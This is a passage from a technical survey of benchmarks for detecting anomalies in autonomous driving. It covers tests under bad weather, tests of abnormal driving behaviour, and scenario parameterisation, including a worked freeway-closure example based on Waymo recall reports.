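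Detection also depends on the kind of rain. The detectors built on Grounding DINO, another pretrained network, caught nearly all images with artificial raindrops on the lens. With the same density model, they missed about a third of the ACDC rain images, which show wet surroundings but no drops on the lens. Reporting only that a detector "recognizes rain" therefore omits whether it recognizes drops on the lens, wet surroundings, or both.

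Keser and colleagues have some evidence that the score measures more than differences between cameras. They ranked Indian images by similarity to Cityscapes and tested how well a network trained on Cityscapes segmented them. Its mean overlap was 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The score therefore partly predicts which images the network will segment poorly. But the gain is under six points even after discarding three quarters of the images, and it may arise only because the familiar-looking streets are emptier.

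### Finding unknown objects in bad weather

Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found to test object detection under a domain shift. They left the object labels unchanged, so the fog itself counted as normal. AP and FPR95 in this table are pixel-level percentages.

| Fog density | AP, U3HS | FPR95, U3HS | AP, P2F | FPR95, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 |
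| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 |

Fog hardly changes P2F's false alarms, and P2F's average precision rises by three points. For U3HS, the false-alarm rate jumps by 19 points in the lightest fog and then falls slightly as the fog thickens. Nearly all the deterioration occurs in the lightest fog, although Schmidt and colleagues describe the result as a correlation between fog density and detection.

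That first step also weakens their case for treating light fog as harmless. When they tried to detect the fog itself in these images, FPR95 was 92.3% at the lightest density. A car relying on U3HS would therefore get many more false alarms about objects, with almost no warning that fog was the cause. Whether light fog matters depends on the detector and the task, so segmentation quality alone isn't enough to judge it.

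Other benchmarks use more varied weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu et al., 2025) introduced ComsAmy, a set of 468 web images with 48 kinds of anomaly. The images show clear weather in 250 cases and rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms in the other 218. An object counts as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the Cityscapes classes, is on the driving area or could move onto it, and is big or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. Objects that meet only the first condition are labelled void.

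| Detector | AP, clear | AP, bad weather | FPR95, clear | FPR95, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the predicted class | 32.9 | 19.3 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Pebal | 40.4 | 21.3 | 55.4 | 84.2 |
| RPL | 65.4 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 61.4 |
| RPL with DiffEEL | 72.5 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 47.3 |

DiffEEL, Xia and colleagues' own training method, adds computer-generated anomalies. It improves RPL in all weathers, but the gap in average precision between clear and bad weather grows from about 16 points to 18. When they averaged the results of two detectors for each condition, sandstorms, blizzards and rain reduced performance the most, while night, frost and fog reduced it less.

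However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of weather. Its clear-weather and bad-weather images show different objects in different places, and smaller or better-hidden animals would lower the scores even in clear weather. Average precision also depends on how much of the image the anomalies fill, which may differ between the two groups.

*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has more images, and its weather is synthetic. An image generator used the layouts of American street scenes to render them in clear, rainy, foggy, snowy, cloudy or night-time conditions. A second program chose a plausible position and size for an unknown object, and a generator painted it in. This produced 10,230 training images with 93 kinds of anomaly. Liu, Li and colleagues picked 1,200 of these by hand as the test set, so anyone who trains on the full set also trains on the test images.

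Liu and colleagues compare four detectors in clear and adverse weather across six kinds of scene, such as tunnels and motorways. In their results table, bad weather lowers average precision and raises FPR95 by at most 2 points each. Their introduction reports a larger effect, a rise in average FPR95 from 7.8% to 11.0%, but the table doesn't support this.

Bad weather lowers RPL's average precision by about 16 points in ComsAmy and by no more than 2 in *ClimaOoD*. ComsAmy's bad-weather images may contain objects that are harder to detect, or generated storms may hide less than real ones. For a detector trained on photographs, even a generated clear day is a domain shift, which could also make the drop in *ClimaOoD* smaller. These explanations can't be separated with either benchmark, because neither shows the same object in the same scene with only the weather changed.

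### Crossing weather with objects

A two-by-two design allows that comparison. The tester leaves one condition out of the training data, keeps everything else fixed, and records each scene with and without the condition and with and without an unknown object.

| Weather | Unknown object | Correct output if the shift is an anomaly | Correct output if the shift is only a difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
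| Familiar | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| Familiar | Yes | Object | Object |
| Held out | No | Whole image | No alarm |
| Held out | Yes | Whole image, and the object if the detector can separate it | Object |

*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated dataset close to this design. Its 3,420 training images contain no fog, rain or snow and none of the nine classes chosen as unknown objects, such as bears, cows and bicycles. The test set has 551 ordinary images, 1,668 with unknown objects only, 1,207 with bad weather only and 2,973 with both, plus a small set with the sun overhead. The bad weather comes in two strengths. About a third of the images in every part of the dataset show night, so night is not a domain shift here.

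The results show that detectors need to be tested on unknown objects and bad weather together, because the one that does best in normal weather may do worse in bad weather. On the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, an ensemble of several networks was slightly better at finding unknown objects in normal weather than repeated passes through one network, with an AUROC of 87 against 84. In moderately bad weather, the ensemble scored 65 and the repeated passes scored 75.

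*MUAD* falls short of a full two-by-two test in two ways. The simulator drew camera positions at random, so the four groups don't show matching scenes. Franchi and colleagues also report object-detection scores only for images that contain unknown objects, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms the weather causes by itself.

AnoVox has the parts for a matched version. Bogdoll and colleagues note that removing domains from its training data allows tests under domain shift, though they report no such experiment. A tester could build one as follows:

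1. Remove both hard-rain presets, noon and sunset, from the normal training data and replace their frames with the same number from other presets. Removing only the noon version would leave hard rain in the training set. Removing all five rain presets would create a larger shift.
2. Train every detector on what remains, and set its threshold on separate normal drives in familiar weather.
3. Take one stored scenario description, fix the random seed for the traffic, and render the scene four times.
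4. Reroute other vehicles in the same way in all four versions, because otherwise the traffic would differ along with the object. End each clip before the car hits the object.
5. Repeat with many routes and objects, and compare the four versions of each scene with one another.

Holding out a town gives a less controlled test, because a new town also changes the route, the junctions and the traffic. The tester can't render the same drive in a familiar town and an unfamiliar one. CARLA's weather settings affect only the camera data, so a lidar detector would need a different shift, such as a scanner mounted in a new position.

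An invented example shows what the four versions add. The tester records how often, as a percentage, each of two detectors flags the patch of road where the object stands or would stand.

| Detector | Familiar weather, empty road | Familiar weather, object | Hard rain, empty road | Hard rain, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80 | 40 | 85 |
| B | 1 | 80 | 2 | 60 |

Detector A's score on objects in the rain is misleading because it also flags the empty road there 40% of the time. That score is 25 points higher than detector B's and even seems to improve in bad weather. Adding an object raises A's alarm rate by 79 points in familiar weather but by only 45 in rain, a loss of 34. For detector B, the increase shrinks from 79 to 58 points, a loss of 21. B misses more objects, but its alarms in the rain are a much better indication that an object is there. If the tester wants the rain itself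 flagged, detector A is more promising, and the tester should score its alarms per image.

A drop in detection performance in rain can still have two causes. The rain may be unfamiliar to the detector, or it may hide the object from any camera. To separate the two, the tester can retrain the same detector with heavy rain included in the training data and run it on the same clips. Any performance it regains had been lost to unfamiliarity, and the remaining loss is mostly due to poor visibility.

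The second training run also shows how to compare methods like the one Gao and colleagues propose. Their method generates training images with both new objects and changed weather, then trains the network to score unknown objects well above known ones while keeping known objects' scores similar in the original and changed weather. This is a sensible way to build a detector that works in rain, but if the generated images include hard rain, the detector's result should be compared with those of other detectors trained with rain.

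## Testing with abnormal behaviour

In a single frame, a car swerving out of its lane looks much like a car changing lanes, so a test of abnormal behaviour needs sequences of frames. According to *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most benchmarks with sequences still focus on objects, and AnoVox covers strange objects better than sudden turns or lane crossings.

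Whether a behaviour is abnormal also depends on context. A lane change is ordinary on an empty road but alarming just in front of an oncoming truck. The test car's own actions change what its sensors record. Behaviour also has no clear start or end, so two annotators who agree on the outline of a crate could easily disagree about the frame in which a swerve begins.

### R-U-MAAD: one hand-driven car in recorded traffic

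*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) presents R-U-MAAD, a benchmark that uses tracks instead of images. Detectors receive a map and the positions of all road users as seen from above. The 205,942 training sequences and 39,472 validation sequences come from Argoverse, a collection of recorded city traffic, and have no anomaly labels.

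They made the test scenes as follows:

1. A simple simulator replays a scene from Argoverse's validation set, except for one car.
2. A person drives that car with a keyboard, starting from the original car's position and speed. A vehicle model turns the key presses into smooth movement similar to that in Argoverse.
3. The simulator records the car's position ten times a second.
4. Annotators watch the scene from above and mark each interval as one of 13 abnormal or nine normal manoeuvres. They mark unclear transitions "ignore", and the scoring skips these.

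This produced 80 normal and 80 abnormal sequences, each lasting 1.7 to 10.1 seconds. They contain 5,695 normal time steps, 1,412 abnormal ones and 438 to ignore.

| What the manoeuvre conflicts with | Manoeuvres, with number of abnormal time steps |
|---|---|
| Other road users | Thwarting the car behind (179), cutting in aggressively (126), pushing another car away (84), tailgating (69) |
| The road layout | Leaving the road (186), cancelling a turn (156), turning at the last minute (114) |
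| Both | Driving against the traffic (202), entering the wrong lane (101) |
| Neither | Staggering (92) |
| Depends on the reason | Swerving left (77) or right (26) |

The 80 normal sequences are a useful control because a person drove the car in those too. A detector that merely reacts to keyboard driving will raise false alarms on them.

The replayed cars are less convincing because they can't react to the abnormal driving. Wiederer and colleagues assume that it happens before anyone nearby has time to respond. This assumption is more plausible for a sudden swerve than for several seconds of driving against the traffic, when real drivers would brake or move aside.

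They tested 11 detectors, each of which scored the last 1.6 seconds of movement. The simplest two compare the track with a straight line or with constant speed. The others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the track and rebuilds it. Some of these score the reconstruction error, while others learn a boundary around the compressed normal tracks and score the distance from it. The table gives average precision in per cent, where guessing would score about 20.

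| Method | Car's own track | With other road users | With other road users and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 47.2 | | |
| Straight line | 50.5 | | |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 59.2 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| Autoencoder, boundary learned afterwards | 34.5 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| Autoencoder, boundary learned jointly | 51.4 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

Even the best detectors would be unusable as alarms, because when they are set to catch 95% of the abnormal time steps, each also flags at least 75.9% of the normal ones.

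Adding information about other road users and the map hardly helped the reconstruction methods, although more than half of the abnormal time steps involve other road users. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that detectors need better ways to learn from context. The constant-speed result suggests that part of the test doesn't require context, since a detector can find some anomalies from abrupt movement alone. Tailgating at a steady speed would better test whether a detector has learned anything about the distance between cars.

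### AnoVox: a lead vehicle that brakes

In AnoVox's only temporal anomaly, the test car follows a lead vehicle along a planned route, and the lead vehicle then brakes harder than any vehicle in the training data. AnoVox labels the lead vehicle as an anomaly in both the camera and lidar data while it brakes. About 15.5% of the frames in these scenarios show the anomaly.

Bogdoll and colleagues built only one type of abnormal behaviour because both ways of making more have drawbacks. Software can search for movements that cause trouble, but the results are harder to reconcile with a fixed definition of normal driving. Experts can instead write rules for each manoeuvre, but this takes a lot of engineering.

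AnoVox uses sudden braking as an abnormal behaviour because it is typical of everyday traffic. It counts as abnormal there only because the training data excludes scenarios with hard braking. A detector trained on real recordings could reasonably classify it as normal.

### HF²-VAD_AD: a surveillance method in a moving car

AnoVox's own evaluation covers only content anomalies. *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector on the braking scenarios. It adapts HF²-VAD, a surveillance-camera method that reached an AUROC of 91.1% on a standard set of surveillance videos in *A Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection Framework via Memory-Augmented Flow Reconstruction* (2021).

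The adapted version, HF²-VAD_AD, first draws a box around each vehicle and estimates how the pixels inside move from one frame to the next. One network reconstructs this motion, and another uses the motion and the current image to predict the next image. The frame's score combines the two errors:

$$S_f = w_r \frac{S_r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} + w_p \frac{S_p-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $S_r$ is the error in the reconstructed motion and $S_p$ is the error in the predicted image. The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from the training data, and the weights $w$ set how much each error counts.

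The training set has more than 30,000 frames from 38 normal scenarios in four simulated towns. The test set has 13 scenarios in which the lead vehicle brakes suddenly at intervals. The table compares bounding boxes from an object detector with the simulator's exact boxes. AUROC is calculated per frame and FPR95 per pixel, and both are given in per cent.

| Boxes | Conditions | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
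| Detected | All | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| Detected | Motorway, rain | 76.6 | 1.3 |
| Exact | All | 79.1 | 2.8 |
| Exact | Motorway, sunshine | 74.8 | 3.2 |
| Exact | Motorway, rain | 91.7 | 99.3 |

The false-alarm rates are low partly because every pixel outside a box automatically scores zero. If ordinary vehicles fill 3% of the normal pixels, a program that flags every vehicle gets an FPR95 of about 3% without recognizing any behaviour. With detected boxes, the FPR95 also covers only the area where those boxes overlap the exact boxes, so it leaves out vehicles that the object detector missed.

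The 99.3% in the last row has the same cause. If more than 5% of the anomalous pixels score close to zero, the threshold must fall so low that it flags the whole image. This happened in the setting with the best AUROC, so neither the AUROC nor the 99.3% alone describes the detector well.

The detector's performance came almost entirely from motion reconstruction. With the weight on image prediction set to zero, AUROC was 79.13%, compared with 79.09% for the chosen weights. With image prediction alone, it was 69.15%. Bogdoll and colleagues had matched behavioural anomalies only to prediction methods in their earlier paper on world models. This result is a reason to test motion reconstruction as well, though it comes from one manoeuvre in 13 scenarios.

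The detector also gave high scores to lead vehicles that were simply turning. Bogdoll and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of this. Such a turn may be unusual relative to the training data, but it shouldn't trigger an alarm.

### DeepAccident: a test built on collisions

*DeepAccident* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes the collision the event to predict. It uses American crash reports to design 12 kinds of collision at junctions, such as those caused by a car running a red light. In CARLA, the software assigns two cars routes that cross and shifts their starting positions so that they reach the crossing point at about the same time. Both cars still react to other traffic, so they collide at varying angles and sometimes hit something else.

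The dataset has 691 scenarios and 57,000 frames. Four vehicles and a roadside unit record each scenario, and some scenarios have no collision. Wang and colleagues also kept unplanned accidents, including some in which cars hit pedestrians.

The baseline detector predicts everyone's movements over the next two seconds and reports an accident if two road users come within a metre of each other. The test applies the same rule to the true movements, so a very close pass can count as an accident. A correct prediction must also put the two road users close enough to their true positions. The score averages over three distance limits $d$:

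$$\text{APA} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d\in\{5,10,15\}}\frac{TP_d}{TP_d+\frac12FP_d+\frac12FN_d}$$

$TP_d$ counts correct predictions within $d$ metres, $FP_d$ false ones and $FN_d$ missed accidents. A system with data from a single car scored 61.9%, and one with data from all four vehicles and the roadside unit scored 69.5%. The single-car system scored 74.7% about one second before the collision but 28.7% about two seconds before.

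Wang and colleagues put collisions in the training, validation and test sets of *DeepAccident*. This is sensible for accident prediction, because a network can learn what usually leads to a crash, but it makes the dataset unsuitable as a controlled test of anomaly detection.

### Abnormal and dangerous are different labels

Abnormality depends on the training data, while danger depends on what could happen next.

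| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal for the detector** | A car drives towards oncoming traffic, which never happens in training | A car cancels a turn on an empty road |
| **Normal for the detector** | A lead vehicle brakes hard, as others often do in training | A car follows at a steady distance |

In *SDAC*, Gong and colleagues define scenario-level corner cases by their potential for collision. Their seven patterns include sudden lane changes, hidden pedestrians, a braking lead car and the test car's own failure to give way. The paper reports no detector scores for these scenarios. Anyone using them as abnormal test cases would first have to check which patterns occur in the training data.

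A perfect anomaly detector can score badly if the test labels mark danger instead of abnormality. Suppose a test has 100 clips: 20 abnormal and dangerous, 20 abnormal but harmless, 20 normal but dangerous, and 40 normal and harmless. The detector flags the 40 abnormal clips. Scored against danger labels, it catches only half of the dangerous clips, and half of its alarms count as false. A developer who trusted these scores might retrain the detector unnecessarily.

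Merging the labels also makes the training set unrepresentative. If every dangerous manoeuvre counts as an anomaly, the tester has to remove all hard braking and close overtaking from the normal data, so the detector learns from much calmer traffic than it will operate in.

A third property, unpredictability, is easy to confuse with the other two. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) ranks recorded scenes by how badly a network predicts the next 2.5 seconds. Busy junctions, turning cars and crossing pedestrians rank highest, although all are part of everyday city driving. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023) includes prediction error in its definition of an anomaly. It alters Argoverse tracks and counts an altered track as a sideways anomaly when it causes a prediction error of more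 than 1.5 metres. Under that rule, some anomalies would count as normal driving if the predictor were better.

### Simulated drivers with odd habits

Simulated drivers can add unintended anomalies, such as the unplanned collisions in *DeepAccident* and the rerouted vehicles in AnoVox. The program that drives the test car can also affect the results. For HF²-VAD_AD's training data, Roach, a driving program trained by reinforcement learning, replaced CARLA's default autopilot. AnoVox's definition of normal driving specifies a different program, CARLA's "behavior agent". If the 13 test scenarios kept that program, the test car brakes and follows other vehicles differently from the car in training, which may cause some of the detector's errors.

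A tester can check for such effects by having the software that will perform the abnormal manoeuvre also drive some normal routes. If the detector raises alarms on those routes, it is probably reacting to the software's driving habits. The 80 normal sequences in R-U-MAAD already provide this check for its human driver.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) uses separate detectors for unusual scenes, the relative motion of two road users, and the movement of individual road users.

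*SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tests detectors on social situations seen from a car, such as a child running away from an adult or a bag left beside the road. The dataset has 15 classes, with 65 abnormal clips and 43 normal ones, nearly all simulated. Some of the normal clips show the same scene as an abnormal clip but without the abnormal event, for instance a dog that stays on its lead. Each class has a severity rating separate from its anomaly label, so a left-behind bag can be abnormal without calling for immediate braking.

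The 11 detectors tested had AUROCs between 37.4% and 57.2%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond to motion and appearance but miss relationships between people. That is plausible for the child and the adult, but it can't explain every miss, because the classes also include collisions and cyclists losing control, which involve unusual motion. The training set also contains anomalies from 12 of the 15 classes.

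They also gave still frames to Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a vision-language model, and asked whether anything was "dangerous or unusual". It answered yes for all 220 abnormal frames and all 80 normal ones. The question doesn't separate danger from abnormality, and a still frame doesn't show whether a child is running towards an adult or away. The result is a clear reason not to use this model with this question, but it doesn't show how well a larger model would do with video.

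Other models make the opposite error. In *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), pretrained vision-language models detected almost none of the collisions in dashcam videos and repeatedly classified clips as "Normal Driving". A test needs both normal and abnormal clips to reveal both kinds of error.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, make the car's own action part of the definition. Driving past a stop sign printed on a billboard is normal, and braking for it is an anomaly. The same scene can therefore have either label. Their monitor works in two stages:

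1. A vision-language model watches 2.5 seconds of video that end before the decisive action, and chooses what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. The model receives a description of what the car did and applies a fixed rule to decide whether the two match.

On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77.3% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the normal clips. The same model, given only the video and a single question, detected 53.6% and wrongly flagged 7.2%. In a variant with a hand-chosen decision time for each clip, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are more worrying for a passenger.

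The study also shows that near-duplicates can inflate a score. When Adejumo and colleagues fine-tuned the model and tested it on new variants of familiar scenarios, accuracy was 93.6%, compared with about 73% when they held out whole groups of scenes.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models directly, checking whether they react to an imminent hazard in their path. The models include world-action models, which combine a world model with the choice of actions. A model could pass this test without recognizing anything as abnormal.

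### Delay as well as frames

Most of these tests score each frame separately, so the result depends on where the annotators put the start and the end.

| Benchmark | Anomaly starts | Anomaly ends | Unclear frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-MAAD | When annotators judge it abnormal | When annotators judge it over | Left out |
| AnoVox braking scenarios | When the sudden braking starts | When the lead vehicle has stopped | No separate label |
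| *SENSE-VAD* | When the abnormal condition is unmistakable | Usually at the end of the clip | Normal |

Under *SENSE-VAD*'s rule, if a detector raises the alarm when someone abandons a bag and then stops, every later frame in the clip counts as a miss. The test clips last a minute and a half on average, so a detector that gives one useful warning could still be marked as missing hundreds of frames. In the braking scenarios, the label ends once the lead vehicle has stopped, although the vehicle may still be blocking the lane.

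Frame scores also do not reflect when the alarm came. Suppose a lead vehicle brakes for two seconds, which is 20 frames in AnoVox. One detector flags the first ten frames and another flags the last ten. Both catch half of the anomalous frames, but at 50 kilometres an hour the car with the second detector travels about 14 metres further before the warning.

*A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) divides the total delay into computing time and the time a method needs to see enough of the video. R-U-MAAD's detectors may need to observe more than one abnormal time step, because in the first, 15 of the 16 positions they examine can still be normal. For Adejumo and colleagues' monitor, the variant with hand-chosen decision times has a median computing time of 46.9 seconds per clip, which is acceptable for sorting recordings but too slow for braking.

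A delay score needs a limit on false alarms. *CaTDet* (2018) proposed mean delay alongside average precision for detecting objects in video. Its delay measure penalizes only late or missed detections, so a detector that always raises an alarm would have no delay. *A Modular and Unified Framework for Detecting and Localizing Video Anomalies* (2021) therefore combines average delay with precision in one score.

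For a driving test, separate figures are easier to interpret. The tester can set the threshold on normal drives, for example to allow one false alarm per hour, and then measure the time from the start of each anomaly to the first alarm. The tester also needs to count missed anomalies separately, because simply leaving them out of the average detection time would favour a detector that catches only the easiest anomalies.

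## Why a corner-case category does not determine a test scenario

To judge the timing of an alarm about a braking car, the tester must know when the car braked, how fast it was going and how far ahead it was. A corner-case category does not specify these details. A "contextual anomaly" is a familiar object in an unusual place. Breitenstein and colleagues illustrate it with a tree that fell on the street in a storm, traffic cones around an oil spill that is no longer visible, and a car parked on the pavement.

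The category describes a kind of surprise, but a simulator needs a road with lanes, a position for the tree, a speed for the test car and some weather. If anything moves, the simulator also needs a trigger, the condition that starts the movement.

### From a sentence to a set of numbers

Engineers who test automated vehicles often divide this work into the three levels from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel and colleagues, 2018).

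A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a person steps out from behind a parked trailer". At this level the tester decides who is involved, what happens and in what order.

A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with parameters, each with a range. The test car's speed might be 20 to 50 kilometres an hour, and the person might start walking when the car is 5 to 40 metres away. The tester decides which quantities vary, how far they vary and which combinations make no sense.

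A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter. If the logical scenario has $n$ parameters with the ranges $R_1$ to $R_n$, a concrete scenario is a single point:

$$c = (p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n), \qquad p_i \in R_i$$

Only scenarios at this last level can be run. Menzel and colleagues point out that a tester can derive any number of concrete scenarios from a continuous range by making the steps between values small enough.

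*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. To turn a concrete scenario into a test, somebody therefore also has to decide what the detector or the car should do.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of concrete scenario, attribute-level and trajectory-level. An attribute-level scenario might give a car's starting speed and leave its later movement to the simulator's driving program, so two simulators can produce different videos from the same scenario. A trajectory-level scenario fixes where the car is at every moment.

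According to *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), testers can also start from a recorded drive, extract concrete scenarios from it, and assign each to a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values. A recorded event that fits none of the existing ranges shows that the ranges are too narrow or that a logical scenario is missing.

### Six layers of a traffic scene

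A tester who invents parameters from memory will forget some. The PEGASUS model, which Bogdoll and colleagues summarize in their 2021 paper on corner-case descriptions, provides a checklist with six layers:

1. The road, including its geometry.
2. Traffic infrastructure, such as permanent signs and traffic lights.
3. Temporary changes to the road or the infrastructure, such as roadworks.
4. Movable objects, including vehicles and pedestrians.
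5. The environment, such as the weather.
6. Digital information, meaning maps and radio messages to and from vehicles.

These layers apply to both ordinary and unusual scenes and don't correspond to the corner-case levels. For example, a domain shift could come from an unfamiliar road layout in layer 1 or from fog in layer 5. The checklist also has no layer for the test car's cameras and lidar, so the tester has to specify those separately.

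### A worked example: the closed freeway lane

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of them had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that this car drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

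Similar incidents had occurred in the spring, and the recall notice for those is more useful for writing a scenario. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, several cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. Waymo attributed the incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. It updated the software in June, so the causes in November may have been different.

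These events touch at least four corner-case levels:

- **Scene.** Cones and extra signs are familiar things in an unusual place or number.
- **Object.** A road-building machine may be of a kind that the training data lacks.
- **Scenario.** Patrol cars holding back traffic are recognizable only over several frames.
- **Method.** The software may have learned from too few closures of this type.

A company whose cars drive on freeways has presumably trained its software on roadworks, so a closure may not be an anomaly for that software. The explanation about priorities also describes a fault that an anomaly detector might not prevent, because a car can recognize the cones and still drive between them to avoid something else.

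None of the four labels specifies the distance between two cones. A functional scenario based on the May events could read: "Cones close the right-hand lane of a freeway. The test car drives in the next lane, and the vehicle ahead of it brakes to a stop." The table shows a logical and a concrete version of this scenario. All the values are invented for illustration, not taken from Waymo or the regulators.

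| Layer | Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Lanes in the direction of travel | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| Road | Curve radius | 600 m to straight | Straight |
| Infrastructure | Permanent speed limit | 90 to 105 km/h | 105 km/h |
| Temporary changes | First warning sign to first cone | 200 to 1,500 m | 500 m |
| Temporary changes | Distance between cones | 10 to 40 m | 30 m |
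| Movable objects | Speed of both vehicles before braking | 60 to 105 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Movable objects | Gap to the vehicle ahead | 15 to 60 m | 30 m |
| Movable objects | Braking of the vehicle ahead | 2 to 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Movable objects | Trigger: test car's distance past the first cone | 0 to 300 m | 100 m |
| Movable objects | Workers in the closed lane | 0 to 6 | 2 |
| Environment | Light | Day, dusk or night | Night |
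| Environment | Rain | None to heavy | None |
| Digital information | Closure marked on the car's map | Yes or no | No |

The scenario file must also specify everything else. Here the vehicle ahead is a van, and another car stays beside the test car, on its left. Any workers stand still in the closed lane, two metres apart, starting 200 metres past the first cone.

A small change to one value can turn this scenario into a different test without changing its categories. At 90 kilometres an hour, or 25 metres a second, the van needs about 52 metres to stop. The test car needs 77 metres if it reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. With the 30-metre gap, it has 82 metres available and can stop in its lane. With a 20-metre gap, which is also within the range, it has only 72 metres and will hit the van unless it swerves between the cones towards the workers.

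The pass criteria also depend on what is being tested. A driving system passes the 30-metre version if it stops without touching the van or entering the closed lane. An anomaly detector trained on data without roadworks might have to raise an alarm about the cones at least 100 metres before the first one. A detector trained on data with plenty of roadworks should not raise an alarm about the same cones. For that detector, only the van's braking could count as an anomaly, and only if the training data contains no braking that hard.

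### Counting the combinations

AnoVox shows how quickly the number of concrete scenarios grows. The simulator offers 8 towns, 14 presets for weather and time of day (by the count in the paper's text) and 178 strange objects:

$$8 \times 14 \times 178 = 19{,}936$$

Recording these at 20 seconds each would take about 111 hours. Automatic generation can produce at most 17,136 of the combinations, because Bogdoll and colleagues let the software place only 153 of the objects.

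So far each object has appeared in just one position, with the test car at one speed. Testing ten positions and five speeds would raise the total from 19,936 to 996,800 scenarios and the recording time to about 5,500 hours.

AnoVox contains 1,228 recorded scenarios, totaling just under seven hours. Some are normal training drives, and others show the braking lead vehicle. Even if each had shown a different combination of town, weather and object, they would cover about 6% of the 19,936 combinations and 0.12% of the larger total.

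A well-equipped laboratory could still record the larger set. A hundred computers running in real time would need a little over two days, and the data would take up roughly a petabyte at AnoVox's average of about a gigabyte per scenario. But two more parameters with ten values each would bring the total recording time to about 63 years of driving. The freeway table has 13 parameters. Two values for the map entry and three for each of the other 12 give more than a million concrete scenarios for a single functional scenario.

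### What sampling leaves open

Instead of running every combination, the tester can estimate how often the detector fails from a random sample. This works well for common failures, but the sample can easily miss rare ones. If the detector fails in one scenario out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 scenarios.

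The result also depends on how often each value is drawn, and a larger sample doesn't change that. If every object in AnoVox is equally likely, the chance of drawing one from the group with the statues and Pokémon figures is 67 in 178, or more than a third. A detector that is good at finding statues can then have a low miss rate even if it often misses cardboard boxes. A tester who wanted the miss rate on real roads would have to weight each object by how often cars encounter it, and there is hardly any data on this for rare objects.

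The Waymo recall illustrates how little is known even about a frequent type of event. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Calculating a failure rate from these 11 incidents would also require the number of closed lanes that the cars passed correctly.

Sampling also can't produce anything that the logical scenario leaves out. California cited two incidents, and the freeway table represents only the kind with cones. However many concrete scenarios a tester draws from the table, none will include a patrol car holding back traffic, because the table has no parameter for one. Someone has to think of the patrol car first or find it in a recording.

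### "All categories covered"

Nobody can test every scenario, so a benchmark's makers might report coverage by category instead, counting each corner-case type as covered if they have a scenario for it. Breitenstein and colleagues' scheme for cameras has nine types, so nine short clips would be enough to report full coverage.

The ticks mean little because the types have no boundaries. Breitenstein and colleagues explain them with 28 example situations, three or four per type, and write that the number of possible corner cases is infinite. A tester therefore can't calculate what share of them a dataset contains. A dataset with one fallen tree in daylight gets the same tick for "contextual anomaly" as one with 10,000 scenes of fallen trees, cones and badly parked cars.

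The types also overlap. In the scheme, cones around an old oil spill are a contextual anomaly and a junction with a construction site and many additional signs is a collective anomaly, so the closure on Route 101 could be either. A car parked on the pavement is a contextual anomaly, but one parked at right angles to its neighbours is a novel scenario. A dark, rainy street with heavy oncoming traffic is a domain shift, while a traffic jam is a collective anomaly. Two testers could classify the same clips differently, and one would report a gap where the other reported full coverage.

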